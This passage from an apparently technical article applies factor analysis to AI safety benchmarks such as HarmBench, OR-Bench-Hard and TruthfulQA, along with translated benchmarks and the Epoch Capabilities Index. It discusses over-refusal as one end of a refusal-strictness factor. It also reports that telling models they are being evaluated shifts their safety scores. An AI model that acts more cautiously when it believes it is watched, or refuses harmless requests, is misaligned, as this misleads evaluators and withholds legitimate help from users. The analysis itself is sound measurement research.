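| Parallel analysis with shuffled answers | Items | At most 22 |

AIC and BIC both reward a good fit and penalize each extra parameter, but BIC's penalty is larger here. Going from two factors to three improved the fit by 22,594 on the scale both criteria use, and added 5,053 loadings. AIC's penalty is 2 per loading, or 10,106 in total, so it favors three factors. BIC's penalty per loading is the logarithm of the number of AI models, which is 4.9 here, or about 24,700 in total, so it favors two. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues conclude that at least two factors are robust and use three to describe the data, which seems fair.

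They call the three factors refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. Together these explain 77 percent of the variance in the eight abilities, compared with 47 percent for a single factor. Refusal strictness is the best supported of the three. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which reward refusing harmful requests, are at one end, and OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards answering harmless requests that look harmful, is at the other. An AI model that refuses everything does well on the first two benchmarks and badly on the third, so an average "safety score" partly cancels out the differences in strictness that it should measure.

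The other two factors rest on two benchmarks each. The truthfulness factor combines TruthfulQA with Do-Not-Answer, which tests refusals. The contextual harm factor combines AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, with Health-ORSC. A program graded AdvBench and Health-ORSC by searching for fixed phrases, while the other six benchmarks used some kind of trained grader. The contextual harm factor may therefore be partly a product of the grading. Regrading both benchmarks with a language model would be a simple way to check.

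A single benchmark can also contain several factors, which an analysis with one ability per benchmark can't detect. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) examines HarmBench by itself and rejects a clean single-factor account. It compares the components of the item correlations with those of random matrices with the same shape and per-item success rates. The comparison shows that the answers are not independent, but it is less conclusive about the number of factors because difficulty factors can also produce large components.

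### What a successful prediction shows

Accurate predictions of held-out data, which researchers often present as evidence for their factors, support the estimated probabilities but not the choice of axes, because every rotation of the factors gives the same predictions. BenchPress's success with two factors, for example, is evidence that two dimensions are enough to forecast scores, but it doesn't show what those dimensions are.

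One statistical model in the HarmBench study assigns every item in advance to one of three factors, according to whether the request is standard, depends on added context, or concerns copyright. It performed almost exactly as well on held-out answers as a competing statistical model, so we can't tell from this comparison whether those three categories are the right factors.

The difficulty of the test also depends on which answers the researcher hides. If only scattered answers are missing, the fit still includes other answers from the same AI model and to the same item. Leaving out whole AI models is a harder test. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues did this at the item level, estimating the item parameters from four fifths of the AI models and computing how probable the answers from the remaining fifth were.

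| Factors | Improvement in held-out log-likelihood | Average probability given to the actual answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | | 66.0% |
| 2 | 14,718 | 67.4% |
| 3 | 6,794 | 68.1% |
| 4 | 2,286 | 68.4% |

The last column is the geometric mean likelihood per answer, taken over all 677,370 answers. The improvements are far too large to be chance if the answers are independent, but the second and third factors together raise this mean by only about two percentage points. One factor therefore predicts answers almost as well as three. Understanding the benchmarks requires the second factor, because a one-factor model does not separate truthfulness from refusal strictness.

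These held-out AI models are also nearly always closely related to some of the AI models used for the fit, because the split was random and seven developers supplied 122 of the 192 AI models in the study. Alibaba's Qwen series alone supplied 36. Holding out a whole family, or every AI model released after a certain date, would better test whether the factors apply to the next generation.

Leaving out whole tasks tests whether the abilities extend to tasks that played no part in estimating them. The thesis on BIG-Bench Hard did this for each of its 19 subtasks. It used the lowest 80 percent of scores on the omitted subtask to learn how that subtask depends on the factors, then predicted the top 20 percent. The errors were uneven, with three subtasks producing 60 percent of the total squared error. One of the three was the puzzle about who is lying, on which Luo and colleagues found AI models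 that gave the same answer, such as "Yes", to every question. Reasoning factors can hardly predict scores produced this way.

#### Evidence from changing an AI model

Changing an AI model and seeing which of its factor scores change gives better evidence about the axes. Burnell and colleagues' data include something close to this. OpenAI's GPT-3 came in several sizes, and the InstructGPT versions were trained further to follow instructions. The table gives the differences between the two versions' published factor scores at the three smaller sizes.

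| Size | Comprehension | Language modelling | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | +0.20 | −3.49 | +0.03 |
| Babbage | +0.18 | −1.51 | −0.01 |
| Curie | +0.15 | −1.09 | −0.05 |

The instruction-trained versions are much worse at language modelling and otherwise nearly unchanged. If the axes mixed language modelling with comprehension, the same difference would appear as a change on both. This is stronger evidence for a separate language modelling axis than any amount of predictive accuracy could be. The comparison isn't a controlled experiment, since the versions may differ in other ways, and these same AI models helped to define the factor. No similar comparison is available for the boundary between comprehension and reasoning.

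Fonseca Rivera and colleagues prompted AI models with the information that they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible. This raised the models' estimated ability on HarmBench by a median of 1.69 logits. A factor that changes this much in response to a sentence of instructions looks more like a disposition than a capability. People who use the score need to know which one it measures, because a developer can change a disposition without teaching the model anything.

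### Item parameters for other AI models and other languages

If an item's loading describes the item, the loading should stay roughly the same when other AI models answer that item. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues split their AI models into two random halves, fitted a 2PL to each, and picked the 25 items with the highest discrimination in the first half. In the second half, those items kept only 28 percent of their estimated discrimination on AdvBench and 38 percent on HarmBench.

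Most of this loss is probably a selection effect. With fewer than a hundred AI models in each half, discrimination estimates are so uncertain that the highest ones tend to be too high by chance. Adding priors that pull extreme values towards typical ones raised the figures to 68 and 76 percent. This large improvement is a good reason to distrust lists of "most discriminating items" from unregularised fits.

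The same caution applies to short tests. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues chose 25 items for each of their three factors and tried them on held-out AI models. For truthfulness, the short test ranked the models much better than 25 random items, with a rank correlation of 0.83 against 0.67. For contextual harm, it did only slightly better, with 0.89 against 0.87.

#### Translation

A translated benchmark is a demanding test of item parameters, because the same AI models answer what should be the same questions. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (November 2026) fitted the Rasch model, the 2PL and the 3PL separately in each language. The mathematics benchmark had 250 problems in 11 languages, and the MMLU selection had 400 questions in 7. This is the average rank correlation of each parameter between pairs of languages:

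| Item parameter | Mathematics | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty (Rasch) | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Guessing floor (3PL) | 0.35 | 0.36 |
| Discrimination (2PL) | about 0.10 | about 0.10 |

When items are translated, their difficulty carries over moderately well, but their discrimination hardly carries over at all. This is a problem for factor analysis because an item's discrimination is its loading in a one-factor model. The study did not fit several factors, but since loadings on a single factor change this much in translation, a factor structure found in English data can't be assumed to hold in Swahili.

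Noise could explain some of the low correlation, because there were only about a hundred AI models. The study checked for this by splitting the AI models in half within each language and found strong agreement between the halves, which suggests that the differences between languages are real. However, some of that agreement could come from related AI models in both halves making the same mistakes. The correlation could also be low because many of these AI models, all with fewer than 20 billion parameters, are weak in the less common languages, and an item can't separate AI models that are all close to guessing.

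The study also found that, after adjusting for the overall difficulty of each language, 48 percent of the mathematics items and 32 percent of the MMLU items were significantly easier or harder than in English. For MMLU in Swahili, the figure was 69 percent. Across all the items tested, the average shift changed the chance of a right answer by about 22 percentage points.

Rankings of AI models carried over between languages much better. The study selected the most informative half of the items in one language and used them to rank held-out AI models in another. For mathematics, the rank correlation with the full benchmark was about 0.95 or 0.96 under all three equations. For MMLU, it was 0.88 with the Rasch model, 0.78 with the 2PL and 0.73 with the 3PL. Most of the loss on MMLU comes from the difficulty estimates, since selecting items by the 2PL's difficulties alone gave 0.80, and adding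 discrimination lowered this only to 0.78. Selecting items by their average accuracy, without an item response model, worked as well as the Rasch model.

The rankings transfer because they average over many items, so shifts in opposite directions cancel. The loadings of single items are not averaged in this way, so a study can find that rankings transfer very well even when the loadings that define its factors do not.

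### One factor for everything: the Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, is the best-known one-factor summary of AI benchmarks. According to Fonseca Rivera and colleagues' online summary of their study, the index puts around 40 benchmarks on a single scale, using a statistical model its creators consider similar in spirit to item response theory. Each AI model gets one capability score, and each benchmark gets a difficulty and a slope, much as an item does in the 2PL.

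Two AI models with the same index therefore have the same predicted score on every benchmark. But two leading models that tie on the index might average 65 and 82 percent on a set of work tasks that people grade by hand.

If these grades behave like success rates, the gap is about 0.9 logits. A second factor could produce it. If the work tasks load 0.5 on some ability that the index barely reflects, the two AI models would need to differ by 1.8 on that ability, which is large but not absurd. Chance could also produce part of the gap. If the grade for a single task varies with a standard deviation of 25 points, and each AI model does ten tasks, the difference between their averages has a standard error of about 11 points.

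The index is meant to summarise a trend across many benchmarks, so it is reasonable to say that a gap on one kind of work does not refute it, and the earlier example with the two standard deviations supports this. An old AI model and a new one differ so much in general ability that the index will usually predict which does better, even on tasks outside it. But when two leading AI models have nearly equal indices, almost all the differences between them are in specialised abilities, which the index leaves out by design.

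The drawback of this defence is that such an index helps least in choosing between the leading AI models, which is when people tend to consult it. A buyer with a particular job in mind would learn more from a small test on that job.

A gap like the one in this invented example also wouldn't establish that "real work" is a second factor, because a factor that affects only one column of a matrix looks exactly like that column's own noise. To tell them apart, researchers would need several separately built sets of hand-graded work, and results on all of them from many more than two AI models.
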